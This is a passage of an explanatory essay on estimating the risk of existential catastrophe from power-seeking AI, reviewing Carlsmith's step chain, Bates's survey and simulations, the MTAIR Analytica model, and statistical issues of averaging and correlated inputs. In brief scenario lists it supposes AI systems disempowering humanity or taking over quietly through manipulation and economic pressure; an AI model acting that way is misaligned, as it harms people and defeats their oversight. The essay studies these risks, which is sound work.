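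Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, searched the forums where people discuss AI risk for models with a probability on every step. He found eleven, which were Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it that kept his steps but changed the numbers. Those numbers didn't fit the contest question, which had no 2070 deadline and assumed that AGI had been invented. Bates therefore ran a survey with a modified chain that drops the timelines step and adds one to exclude cases where people deliberately order an AI to do something catastrophic.

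Forty-two people answered, recruited from the blog Astral Codex Ten and two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Fourteen described themselves as experts, fully or marginally. The averages were:

| Step, if all earlier steps happen | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
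| Nobody deliberately orders a catastrophe | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the chance to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Answer when asked for the total directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The disempowerment step accounts for a little over half of the gap between the two groups, though Bates attributes nearly all of it to that step. Using the experts' 75.9% for that step raises the other group's overall estimate from 18.7% to 24.9%, compared with the experts' 29.6%. Much of the rest of the gap comes from the question about deliberate orders.

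To get a spread instead of one product, Bates borrowed a method from Sandberg and colleagues, who had recombined published estimates for each factor of the Drake equation at random. Bates did the same with survey answers. In Python, the core of the method would be:

```
forecasts = []
for i in range(5000):
    risk = 1
    for step in steps:
        risk *= random.choice(answers[step])
    forecasts.append(risk)
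```

Here `answers[step]` is the list of all respondents' answers to one question. Each simulated forecast might combine one respondent's incentives figure with another's disempowerment figure, which treats a person's answers to different questions as unrelated.

About 51% of the 5,000 forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is one kind of average of these forecasts, and the ordinary mean is several times higher. All these figures come from the version of the essay on Open Philanthropy's website. A later text on the Effective Altruism Forum has the same spread but describes the averages more precisely.

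Many forecasts are low because a high draw can't make up for a very low one. Six draws of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of those draws is 10% instead and another is 100%, the product falls to 1.3%. Even if only one answer in ten to each question is very low, 47% of simulated forecasts will contain at least one.

Bates then checked whether the result depended on particular choices:

- With only the experts' answers, 35% to 40% of forecasts were below 3%, instead of about half.
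- The share was similar with the figures of Carlsmith and his reviewers, after Bates multiplied their odds by 1.5 and set the chance of AGI to 100%. Bates admitted that the 1.5 had no justification except that it reproduced the Future Fund's 15%.
- The unaltered figures of Carlsmith and his reviewers, which answer Carlsmith's question about 2070, also gave many more low-risk forecasts than high-risk ones.
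- When Bates took Carlsmith's probabilities alone and varied them by no more than 1%, the spread almost vanished. The method doesn't produce low forecasts unless the answers really differ.
- Merging steps that might be redundant left four. Forecasts as low as one in a million disappeared, and somewhat fewer fell in the lowest range, but a single low answer was still enough to make the product small.

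These checks make it unlikely that a spreadsheet mistake or one odd group of respondents caused the skew. They can't show that a chain is the right structure, because every version tested is a chain.

Bates also compared the answers behind forecasts below 3% with those behind forecasts above 35%. The two groups differed most clearly on the disempowerment step and the question about deliberate orders, and hardly differed on the incentives step. Bates concluded that funders should pay for research on whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take over. The comparison is useful as a sensitivity analysis because it identifies the disagreement that matters most to the overall estimate.

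It is harder to accept Bates's description of the simulated forecasts as possible worlds, with about even odds that we live in a low-risk one. A commenter on the essay imagined two people who both give humanity a 50% chance of surviving. One thinks the outcome is a toss-up. The other thinks the problem is either so easy that survival is 99% likely or so hard that it is 1% likely, and can't tell which. Only the second believes in low-risk and high-risk worlds, but both would answer 50% on the survey. The 51% is therefore the share of random combinations of survey answers that multiply to less than 3%, not the probability that the risk is that low.

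### An interactive version in Analytica

In 2023 a project called Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) published a version of Carlsmith's chain that anyone can run in a web browser. It is an Analytica model, laid out as a diagram of about 150 linked boxes. The user sets the probability of each of the six steps with a slider, and the model multiplies them. The user can also load, one at a time or together, the probabilities given by the experts whom Open Philanthropy had asked to review Carlsmith's report.

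Where Bates drew from the actual answers, MTAIR fits a smooth distribution to the reviewers' answers for each step. It puts a lognormal on the odds, as in the earlier example of attacks that succeed 20% to 90% of the time. Monte Carlo sampling then carries the six distributions through the multiplication. The results vary enormously with the inputs:

| Inputs | Chance of existential catastrophe |
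|---|---|
| Slider settings on the opening screen of MTAIR's guided tour | 0.37% |
| Carlsmith's original probabilities | 5% |
| Median of the reviewers | 9.15% |
| Distributions fitted to the reviewers' answers | Half the probability below 1%, a tenth above 15% |

MTAIR's makers comment that many AI safety specialists would consider the 0.37% extremely optimistic. The last two rows are hard to reconcile, because a distribution meant to describe the reviewers shouldn't have half its probability below 1% if the median reviewer's figure is around 9%. The two rows may use different selections of reviewers, but randomly mixing answers would produce a gap in this direction, as it did for Bates. A few reviewers have no total because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's steps. They are left out of the comparison, so the people with the strongest doubts about the structure have the least influence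 on the result.

The other addition is an "outside view", an estimate that ignores the steps and is based on how similar claims have fared in the past. MTAIR lists five comparisons. The one that most favours a high estimate treats advanced AI as a second intelligent species, which might displace humans as humans displaced other animals. Another is the poor record of doom forecasters, who tend to forget that people act on warnings. The other three are the odds that this century is the most important in history, the accuracy of long-range forecasting, and the tendency to overestimate what new technologies will do.

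The user reads these arguments, enters a probability based on them, and decides how much weight to give it relative to the chain. If the model takes an ordinary weighted average, a chain estimate of 5% and an outside estimate of 1% combine to 4% when the chain has three times the weight, and to 3% when the weights are equal. The default settings favoured the chain. Participants in a workshop on the model preferred equal weights, partly because market prices at the time showed little sign that investors expected AI to transform the economy.

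The workshop, held with fellows of the PIBBSS research programme, also found that Carlsmith's steps fit some disasters poorly. In one scenario, people willingly hand more and more power to a system that seems well-behaved, and it gains its resources legally. In another, an AI takes over quietly through manipulation and economic pressure. Neither has to cause a trillion dollars of damage along the way. It was also unclear whether money people spend defending themselves should count towards the trillion.

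The alignment step caused more trouble. The participants read it as implying that at least one misaligned system exists somewhere, which doesn't rule out well-behaved systems existing alongside it. An estimate for the next step, high-impact failures, then has to cover several very different situations at once:

- Well-behaved systems already exist and help with defence.
- Earlier accidents have alarmed governments into acting.
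- A dangerous system appears so suddenly that nobody has time to respond.
- Progress is gradual, but every system is misaligned.

A careful respondent would estimate the chance of each situation and the chance of a trillion dollars of damage within it, multiply the two, and add up the results across situations. Someone who moves a slider to 65% has probably pictured only one situation. Several participants suggested splitting the alignment step into whether anyone builds misaligned systems and how hard it is to build aligned ones. They also wanted to replace "advanced capability" with particular skills, such as hacking or spreading propaganda, because the order in which AI acquires these skills affects the later steps. For example, a system that understands its situation before it can plan well might try to manipulate people, get caught, and serve as a warning.

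### Chains against multiple routes

The workshop's complaints concern what belongs inside the steps, while Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection to the chain. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) agrees that the risk by 2070 is at least 5% but considers that number "much too low". In a later essay, he argues that disaster is the default outcome and that a number of things have to go right to prevent it. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, classes Carlsmith's model as conjunctive because the catastrophe needs all six conditions, and Soares's as disjunctive because any one of several conditions is enough to cause it.

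Carlsmith's product is only a lower bound on the total risk, even if all six numbers are right, because a chain leaves out any disaster that skips a step. Suppose there are four independent routes to catastrophe, Carlsmith's and three others, each with a 5% chance. The chance of avoiding all four is 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 81%, so the total risk is about 19%.

A catastrophe may also not require every step in the chain. A commenter on Bates's essay doubted that the incentives step was necessary, because people would build such systems out of curiosity even without a strong reason to. The commenter also thought that an easy solution to alignment would not stop someone from trying a different design with bad results. If so, a low probability on either step lowers the estimate even though the actual risk is no lower.

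Another criticism is that conditional probabilities are hard to estimate, because each question requires respondents to imagine a world in which all the earlier steps have already happened. At the disempowerment step in Carlsmith's chain, they should picture AI systems that have just done a trillion dollars of damage, which suggests the systems are powerful and hard to control. Someone who thinks of today's systems instead will probably give too low an estimate, though the estimate could also be too high, because a disaster on that scale would provoke a response. Another commenter suspected that many survey respondents also shift their answers towards 50%, because anything more definite feels overconfident.

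That habit has little effect on a single estimate but a large effect on the product of six. A person who never goes above 80% can't get a total higher than 26% from a six-step chain, or 11% from a ten-step one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The mistake is to multiply cautious guesses and treat the small product as a finding, though the multiplication itself is correct.

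The same cautious guesses can give opposite answers depending on whether the model lists steps towards disaster or safeguards against it. If a respondent gives 60% to each of six steps that must all happen for disaster to occur, the risk is 4.7%. If the respondent, just as unsure, instead gives 60% to each of six safeguards that must all work for humanity to survive, the chance of survival is 4.7% and the risk is 95.3%. MTAIR's makers point out that widening the ranges has a similar effect. More uncertainty about the steps towards disaster lowers the median risk, while more uncertainty about the safeguards raises it.

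Both framings are biased. Soares's relies on the claim that many groups will build powerful AI and that any one of them could cause the disaster, so every gap has to be closed. But MTAIR's makers mention that humanity got through earlier dangers without a plan that secured its future, and a list of safeguards that must all work excludes that possibility. Carlsmith's framing counts only catastrophes by 2070, though a world that reaches 2070 without one may still be in danger.

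Bates replied that modellers in other fields don't sort models into conjunctive and disjunctive. In Bates's view, a good model multiplies probabilities where several things must all happen and adds them where there are alternatives. Bates thought critics who find Carlsmith's chain unrealistic should publish a more accurate model, with probabilities, instead of calling chains biased. Bates also expected a mixed model to keep the skew towards low forecasts, since any part that multiplies several uncertain steps will behave in the same way. Bates did accept that the general risk of AI being invented and something bad following is substantially higher than the essay's headline figure, and agreed to limit the claim to the one kind of catastrophe in the contest question.

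It is reasonable to ask for a rival model, and Soares had put no probabilities on the parts of his argument. But the lack of a rival doesn't make the chain correct, and a modeller can include that doubt in these tools. Giving 70% weight to Carlsmith's chain, at 5%, and 30% to a model like Soares's, at 90%, produces a total of 30.5%. The less favoured model contributes 27 of those 30.5 points, so the weight between the two structures matters far more than any single step in the chain. Bates had expected MTAIR to settle such structural questions. The 2023 model still contains only one chain, although its makers propose adding a model in which survival needs several things to go right, and a shorter, three-step version of Carlsmith's chain.

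### Letting events happen in either order

In 2023 Bates took up the structural question in a second essay, written for a similar contest at Open Philanthropy. It tests the assumption that timing can be ignored. A chain of steps gives the probability that a disaster eventually happens, but doesn't account for whether something else prevents it first. For example, if researchers find a complete solution to alignment in 2050, a catastrophe that would have happened in 2055 no longer does.

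Bates describes the alternative as a race between out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment, and catastrophes unrelated to AI, such as an asteroid or a pandemic. Whichever comes first decides the outcome. For AI to come first, every step in Carlsmith's chain must still happen, but each step now also takes time. The model simulates the race thousands of times, drawing the dates at random from the answers to Bates's 2022 survey. It holds the probabilities of the steps fixed, so any change in the result must come from the timing.

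A model of whether alignment will be solved before a catastrophe needs a range for each date, because single best guesses would give the same result every time. The survey's median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for solving alignment was 2060, so on the medians alone the solution always comes a few years too late. If the two dates are instead independent and follow bell curves centred on 2055 and 2060, with 90% ranges of about 25 years either way, the solution comes first in about 41% of draws. In the actual survey answers, it came first only about a fifth of the time, partly because some respondents thought alignment would never be solved.

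The estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe was 9.8% with the ordinary chain and 6.7% with the race, about a third lower. Part of this drop isn't good news, because in some draws a nuclear war or a worldwide dictatorship happened first. Moving the date of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, since researchers had longer to find a solution. Switching from the chain to the race therefore changes the estimate least for people who expect powerful AI soon, including the forecasters who now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

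Bates was careful not to call the race a better model in general. It assumes that progress on alignment depends on time rather than money or talent, and it leaves out how governments might react. The assumption that lowers its estimate most is that alignment has a single complete solution, which removes the risk everywhere as soon as somebody finds it. If careless developers could ignore the solution, as the commenter on the first essay feared, the estimate would regain some of the missing three percentage points.

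## Which single number to take from a spread of probabilities

Bates's two essays use the same survey, but the headline risk is 1.6% in the first, while the ordinary chain in the second gives 9.8%. Most of the gap comes from the kind of average used. The 5,000 simulated forecasts in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* have an arithmetic mean of 9.65%, but Bates used their geometric mean of odds, 1.6%, as the headline figure. This mattered for the contest because the Future Fund counted an estimate below 7% or above 35% as a major change from its own 15%.

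The geometric mean of odds takes three steps. For forecasts of 10% and 50%, the odds are 1/9 and 1. Their product is 1/9, and the square root of that is 1/3. Odds of 1/3 correspond to a probability of 25%, compared with an ordinary mean of 30%. With 5,000 forecasts, the second step needs a 5,000th root, which Bates's computer refused to calculate, so Bates used an approximation. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the exact answer. In Python, with the list of forecasts from the previous section:

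```
f = np.array(forecasts)
ordinary = np.mean(f)
odds = np.exp(np.mean(np.log(f / (1 - f))))
geometric = odds / (1 + odds)
```

### The probability of a single event is the mean

A commenter on Bates's essay proposed a game with two coins. Coin A is fair. Coin B lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and the player thinks the two rates are equally likely. The player wins if both coins land heads, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%.

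Out of 1,000 games, each with a newly chosen coin B, about 500 use the 2% coin, and the player wins 1% of them, or 5. The other 500 use the 98% coin, and the player wins 49% of them, or 245. That makes 250 wins, so the chance of winning one game is 25%, the ordinary mean of 1% and 49%.

The argument works for any spread. Let R be the uncertain probability, and let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

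1. The probability of the event equals the mean of X, because the zeros add nothing and each 1 counts in proportion to its probability.
2. If the player knew that R was 49%, the mean of X would be 49%, and likewise for any other value.
3. The player doesn't know R, so the mean of X is the average of the possible values of R, each weighted by its probability. That average is the mean of R.

*Uncertainty about Probability* (Howard, 1988) reaches the same result, using nuclear power plant failure as its example. Howard treats an uncertain probability as a number that a person doesn't know but would immediately adopt as their own probability if they learned it. Until then, to be consistent, they must use the mean of their distribution over that number as the probability of a single occurrence.

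The geometric mean of odds for the coin game gives a probability of 9.0%. The commenter gave 9.85%, but that is the odds before conversion to a probability. Suppose a bet pays the player $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. At a 25% chance of winning, the bet gains $5 on average, since 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5. A player who believed the chance was 9.0% would expect to lose $11 and would turn down a good bet.

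The same commenter's first example was weaker. It had a single coin that lands heads either 1% or 99% of the time, and the commenter objected that the geometric mean gives 9.9% instead of 50%. But 9.9% is the geometric mean of the probabilities. Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 50% here because the two values are symmetrical. It differs from the arithmetic mean of the probabilities only when the spread is lopsided, as it is in the survey.

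Bates's own distribution rules out 1.6% as the overall probability. About 7.6% of the simulated forecasts are above 35%. If that share is the chance that we live in a world with a risk that high, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.66%, to the overall probability.

Bates at first suggested that the geometric mean might suit a contest that scores forecasts by accuracy, then withdrew the suggestion. Such contests commonly use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. In the coin game, forecasting the mean, 25%, gives an average score of 0.188, while forecasting 9% gives 0.213, so the mean is also the better forecast under this scoring.

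### Do probabilities of probabilities mean anything?

Some readers of the essay found it odd to speak of a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%. Putting a probability on a probability is harmless if the two layers combine into one number when someone has to act. *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) requires a person's probability for an event to equal the expected value of the probabilities they consider possible, and uses that value for decisions. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013) argues that a second layer adds nothing, because the model behind a probability already contains the information about its accuracy. In the coin game, "1% or 49%" just describes the two possible coins. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) likewise derives the second layer entirely from the original model.

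Not everyone accepts that only the mean should matter for a choice. Whichever colour wins, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 black and 50 white balls than on one with an unknown mixture. As *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) explains, no set of probabilities fits both preferences, because black and white can't both be less likely in the unknown urn than in the known one. A strict Bayesian has to call the preferences irrational, which some theorists find drastic. But this dislike of unknown chances doesn't support the 1.6%, because someone who has it would presumably want more protection against a catastrophe of uncertain probability, and so would act as if the risk were above its mean.

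### Wider inputs leave the mean of a chain unchanged

Bates's essay presents uncertainty about the steps as the reason why the risk falls from 18.7% to 1.6%. A two-step chain shows what uncertainty does to a product. Suppose the first step has a probability of 20% or 80%, the second has a probability of 10% or 90%, all values are equally likely, and the steps are independent. There are four equally likely products:

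| | Second step 10% | Second step 90% |
|---|---|---|
| First step 20% | 2% | 18% |
| First step 80% | 8% | 72% |

Three of the four products are below 25%, but their mean is exactly 25%, the same as for two steps that are each known to be 50%. The geometric mean of their odds is only 15%. Algebra shows that the match is no accident. If the first step is a or b and the second is c or d, the product of the means is

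(a + b)/2 × (c + d)/2 = (ac + ad + bc + bd)/4

and the right-hand side is the mean of the four products. The same expansion works for six steps with 42 answers each. It does need independence, since steps that tend to be high together have a higher mean product.

Widening the ranges therefore creates more low forecasts and a few very high ones, and the two cancel out in the mean. A commenter pointed out that Bates could have found the mean without running the simulation by multiplying the ordinary means of the answers to the six questions. Bates did so and got 9.74%. The difference from the simulated 9.65% is within the sampling error expected from 5,000 draws.

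The 18.7% "without uncertainty" is higher because Bates averaged each question's answers by odds before multiplying. On questions where most people answer well above 50%, this method gives great weight to near-certain answers. For example, answers of 50%, 99% and 99.99% have an ordinary mean of 83%, but averaging them by odds gives 99%. Most of the forecasts are low after the multiplication, so averaging them by odds gives great weight to the tiny ones and lowers the result.

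| Order of the calculation | Averaging by odds | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Average each question, then multiply | 18.7% | 9.74% |
| Multiply random answers, then average | 1.6% | 9.65% |

Both columns use the same answers. The ordinary mean hardly changes when the simulation adds the spread, while the odds method's results differ by a factor of 12 depending on when the averaging happens. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from the averaging method. If the survey's answers are independent and describe the possible risks, they give no reason to bet on a risk lower than about 9.7%.

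### Averaging the forecasts of several people

Bates replied that both averages were defensible, expressed a weak preference for odds, and said the full distribution mattered more than either. The preference has some support from research on a related problem, how to combine the forecasts of several people who have each considered the whole question.

In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared methods on 69 geopolitical questions that 1,300 forecasters had answered. The geometric mean of odds had better Brier scores than the ordinary mean or the median. Pushing the result further from 50% improved it again. A later test used 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site:

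| Brier score (lower is better) | Recent forecasts count more | All forecasts count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Ordinary mean | 0.122 | 0.138 |

Averaging by odds was best in both columns, but giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the averaging method. The methods differed little in an older experiment with general knowledge questions, possibly because all its probabilities were between 5% and 95%.

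One reason for the better scores may be that extreme forecasts often come from people who know more. Suppose an outsider gives an event 10% and an insider gives it 1 in 1,000. If the insider had said 1 in 10,000 instead, the ordinary mean would stay at about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay in favour of the ordinary mean, simulated experts who look at a developing story at different times. Those who look later have more information and tend to give more extreme forecasts, and the geometric mean of odds did better than the ordinary mean.

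Another possible explanation is that averaging by odds scores well because it usually gives a result further from 50% than the ordinary mean does. That helps whenever forecasters are too cautious, even if the method has no other merit. One test of this pushed both averages on the Metaculus questions away from 50%, each by the amount that worked best for it. Their Brier scores were then the same, though averaging by odds kept a small advantage on a score that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Because the adjustments were chosen after the answers were known, this is weak evidence for either explanation.

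The main theoretical argument for using the geometric mean of the odds is that it handles new evidence consistently. If two experts at 10% and 50% agree that a piece of news triples the odds, they move to 25% and 75%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 25% before the news and 50% after it, and tripling the odds of 25% also gives 50%. The ordinary mean of their probabilities goes from 30% to 50%, but tripling the odds of 30% gives 56%. A group that uses the ordinary mean can therefore get a different result depending on whether it combines its forecasts before or after the news.

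Defenders of the ordinary mean answer that the news should also change how much we trust each expert. Suppose the news had a 90% chance of appearing if the event was coming and a 30% chance otherwise. The first expert would have given the news a 36% chance and the second a 60% chance. If both had equal weight before, the second should now have 62.5% of the weight. The weighted mean of their updated estimates, 25% and 75%, is then 56%, and the inconsistency disappears.

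*Average probabilities, not log odds* also shows that averaging by odds can break the rules of probability. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging by odds gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of 97.4%. Rescaling to 100% fixes the total, but then the answer for the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two. The ordinary mean gives each event one-third.

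Sometimes no average is right. For example, three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the king wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each privately gives the third player a 50% chance. Either of them would have said 0% if they held the king, so the third player must have it and is certain to win. Combining forecasts properly requires knowing what each forecaster has seen, and both averages are shortcuts for when that is unknown.

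This research gives little support to the 1.6% in any case, because it tested people's actual forecasts, not random mixtures of their answers. It instead supports averaging the respondents' direct estimates of the total risk by odds, which gave 23.2%.

A single careless answer can also dominate an average of odds. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the average zero no matter how many people disagree. Bates had to replace answers of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%.

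### What the spread adds to a decision

The mean is enough to decide a bet, but as Bates points out, it can be a poor guide to strategy. In Bates's example, a buyer's new house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then mentions that an electrician called Smith wired some houses in the area badly. Smith's houses have a 50% risk and the others 1%, so for the average to be 10%, the chance that Smith wired this one must be about 18%.

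Suppose a fire would cost $200,000, and rewiring costs $15,000 and reduces the risk to 1%. Counting only the first year, a buyer who can't find out who did the wiring should rewire, because the expected cost is $17,000 with rewiring ($15,000 plus 1% of $200,000) and $20,000 without it (10% of $200,000). A buyer who can find out will rewire only if it was Smith, so the expected cost is $17,000 if it was Smith and $2,000 if it wasn't, for an average of about $4,800. Learning the electrician's name is therefore worth about $12,000. If every house had the same 10% risk, the name would be worth nothing, even though the mean risk would be the same.

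Bates applies this to AI. In a high-risk world, people might be willing to give up much of the economic benefit of advanced AI to prevent a disaster. In a low-risk world, they could treat AI more like natural pandemics, relying mostly on trust and committing large resources if something goes wrong. A policy designed for a middling risk might suit neither world, so Bates wanted funders to spend much more on finding out which world we live in.

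The commenter with the coin game replied that a spread helps only if it separates the right things. Suppose someone picks an urn and then someone draws a ball from it, with a 10% overall chance that the ball is dangerous. The urns could have nearly identical risks of 9.9% and 10.1%, or risks of 1% and 19%, or one urn in ten could have a risk of 99.1% and the rest 0.1%. The last arrangement is the most promising of the three if we can influence which urn gets picked, but it looks discouraging if we can influence only the draw, because the choice of urn has already nearly settled the outcome.

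Survey results don't show whether a policy could change the probabilities. Suppose three-quarters of experts think that building a safe system will be close to impossible, and the rest think it will be easy. The difficulty might be a fact of nature that no policy can change. Or it might depend on who builds the system, because a rich company can afford a safety team and a small group can't. In that case, a policy that limits who can build such systems would change the probabilities.

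To use a spread in a decision, a modeller should therefore divide the possibilities by facts that the decision can't change, such as who wired the house. The modeller should then estimate what each action would achieve in each case and take the mean across cases. The spread of Bates's simulated forecasts mixes such facts with things that governments and companies could still affect, so it isn't enough by itself to determine whether work on AI risk is worthwhile.

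### Which number to report

The mean gives the probability of a single event, but it can be badly misleading when used for anything else. Suppose one expert gives an institution a 10% chance of failing each year, and an equally credible expert gives it a 0.1% chance. The chance that it fails next year is the mean, 5.05%. If that rate applied every year, the institution would last 20 years on average and have a 0.6% chance of surviving a century. But the first expert's estimate implies an average lifetime of 10 years and the second's implies 1,000, so the expected lifetime is 505 years. The chance of surviving a century is 45%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the second expert is right. For yearly risks, the modeller should calculate the final quantity under each estimate and then average the results.

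| What the spread contains | Number to report | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values of one risk, for a bet or a cost-benefit calculation | Mean | The 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and how much of the mean comes from the highest values |
| Results of rival models, one of which is roughly right | Mean, weighted by the probability of each model | Each model's result and weight |
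| Several people's considered forecasts of the same event | Geometric mean of odds, with the ordinary mean beside it | The number of people and the range of their answers |
| The same, with some careless or extreme answers | Median, or either average without those answers | Which answers the modeller dropped, and why |
| A yearly risk that applies for many years | Mean of the final quantity, such as survival to 2100 | The result for each yearly rate |
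| Situations that call for different actions | The mean result of each action | The probability of each situation, the best action in it, and the value of finding out |

Bates's simulation belongs in the first row if its forecasts represent possible levels of risk. In that case, the number to report is 9.65%, with a note that about half of the forecasts are below 3%.

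## Inputs wrongly treated as independent

The 9.65% from Bates's simulation is right only if the survey's answers to different questions are unrelated. Most models built with these tools make the same assumption about their inputs, often without the author noticing. Guesstimate multiplies two cells draw by draw, but it samples separately entered ranges independently, so a high value from one is as likely to be paired with a low value from the other as with a high one. Squiggle and squigglepy do the same. The output looks the same whether or not the author considered this assumption.

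Inputs to AI risk estimates often move together. For example, if AI systems turn out to be better at hacking than expected, there will probably be more attacks, and each will probably reach more victims.

### What dependence does to a product

In a chain of two steps whose probabilities are each equally likely to be 10% or 90%, each step has a 50% chance overall. If the two probabilities are independent, both steps happen 25% of the time. If they are always high or low together, both steps happen 81% of the time in the high case and 1% in the low case, an average of 41%.

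| How the two probabilities are related | Both steps happen | At least one happens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 75% |
| High or low together | 41% | 59% |
| One is high when the other is low | 9% | 91% |

The two figures in each row add up to 100% because, for any two events, the chance of both plus the chance of at least one equals the sum of their separate chances. Dependence that raises one figure therefore lowers the other. When events tend to happen together, ignoring the dependence makes a chain model underestimate the risk and a model with several alternative routes to disaster overestimate it. The four 5% routes in the discussion of Soares gave a total of about 19% when treated as independent, but the total could be as low as 5% if all four tend to occur in the same circumstances.

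The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, which is the average product of the two inputs' deviations from their means. Here the inputs are always either both 40 points above their means or both 40 points below, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which raises the mean from 25% to 41%.

Each probability in Carlsmith's chain is conditional on the earlier steps, which avoids this problem when each step has a single, carefully chosen number. In the example, seeing the first step happen is evidence that its probability was 90%, and therefore that the second step's is too. This raises the chance of the second step from 50% to 82%, and 50% × 82% is 41%. The problem arises when a modeller enters a range for each step and the software draws from the ranges separately, because the second range is then still centred on 50% and doesn't account for the first step having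 happened.

### The loss example with linked inputs

The invented model of cyber losses multiplied three independent lognormal inputs and gave a median of $10 million and a mean of $189 million. Each input's logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.40. If every pair of logarithms has a correlation of ρ (1 means that they move in perfect step, 0 that they are unrelated), the square of the standard deviation of the result is

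σ² = 3 × 1.40² + 6 × ρ × 1.40²

At a correlation of 0.5, σ² doubles from 5.88 to 11.76. The median stays at $10 million (e<sup>16.12</sup>) because the correlation doesn't affect μ. The mean, which is the median times e<sup>σ²/2</sup>, rises to about $3.6 billion.

| Correlation | 90% range of yearly losses | Mean | Chance of more than $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | $455,000 to $220 million | $58 million | 0.7% |
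| 0 | $185,000 to $540 million | $189 million | 3% |
| 0.2 | $89,000 to $1.1 billion | $613 million | 5% |
| 0.5 | $36,000 to $2.8 billion | $3.6 billion | 9% |
| 1 | $10,000 to $10 billion | $68 billion | 14% |

All five rows have the same three input ranges and the same median, so an author who checks only those will see nothing wrong. The last row matches the shortcut of multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together, which is correct only when the inputs always rise and fall together. The first row could apply if attacks that hit many organisations mostly hit small ones, which lose less.

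The $3.6 billion mean also needs some caution, because half of it comes from years with losses above $1.3 trillion, which occur in about one draw in 3,300. With Squiggle's default of 1,000 draws, nearly three runs in four will contain no such year and will usually report a much lower mean. An author who considers a trillion-dollar year impossible should put an upper limit on the inputs before deciding whether the correlation is 0.4 or 0.5.

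Small correlations also matter more as the number of inputs grows. For n equally uncertain inputs, a correlation of ρ between each pair multiplies σ² by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. A correlation of 0.5 doubles σ² when there are three inputs, but 0.2 is enough when there are six.

### Bates's survey, one person at a time

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* lists dependence between inputs among its main weaknesses and calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Bates's example is that the first human-level AI might be a copy of a human brain in software. The kind of AI that people manage to build would then affect how hard it is to align.

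A commenter suggested a simple test. If people's answers to different questions are unrelated, multiplying six answers from six random respondents should give about the same distribution as multiplying each person's own six answers. Bates tried it:

| | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed across respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |

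Some respondents skipped questions, so the rows wouldn't match exactly even if the answers were independent. But a mean that is 80% higher suggests that people who gave a high answer to one question tended to give high answers to others.

Bates defended the assumption of independence on several grounds. Bates knew of no strong theoretical case that particular steps in Carlsmith's chain were closely linked. Some people had suggested that steps might be linked because a more revolutionary AI would be more tempting to use, more exposed to situations where it could do damage, and harder to stop. Bates thought the earlier check that merged redundant steps covered this, because the forecasts were still mostly low with four steps instead of six. Bates also calculated the correlation between each pair of questions and found more than chance would produce, but most of it involved the question of whether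 alignment is easy.

The check with merged steps supports the claim that low forecasts are common, but Bates accepted that dependence would change the averages. The table of correlations could miss dependence that matters, because it highlighted only those significant at the 5% level, which with 42 respondents means a correlation of at least about 0.3. If all 15 pairs had a correlation of 0.2, most would not be highlighted, but σ² in a six-step product of lognormals would double. The commenter who had first raised the problem asked, more usefully, how much of the variation in all six answers a single factor, such as general optimism, could explain.

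Bates concluded that dependence might be lowering the result by about half, but that this didn't invalidate an estimate whose uncertainty spans factors of ten. That is reasonable if the aim is only to tell whether the risk is nearer 1% or 10%, but a mean of 17.3% justifies spending nearly twice as much on prevention as a mean of 9.6%. Still, the choice of average matters more here, since it changes the result by a factor of six or seven, while dependence changes the ordinary mean by a factor of 1.8.

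Whether 17.3% is the better estimate depends on why the answers are related. A respondent who is pessimistic by temperament might give high answers throughout, or might decide on the total first and choose six numbers to fit it. If that is the main reason, the dependence is an error, and mixing the answers removes it. But a respondent might also expect very capable AI and correctly infer that this makes several steps more likely. Mixing the answers then discards real information about the world. Mixing also produces thousands of combinations, whereas keeping each person's answers together leaves at most 42 products. The survey answers don't show how much of the dependence is error and how much is information. Someone who finds the two explanations equally plausible could give each version half the weight, for a mean of about 13.5%.

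### Aida and Bjorn

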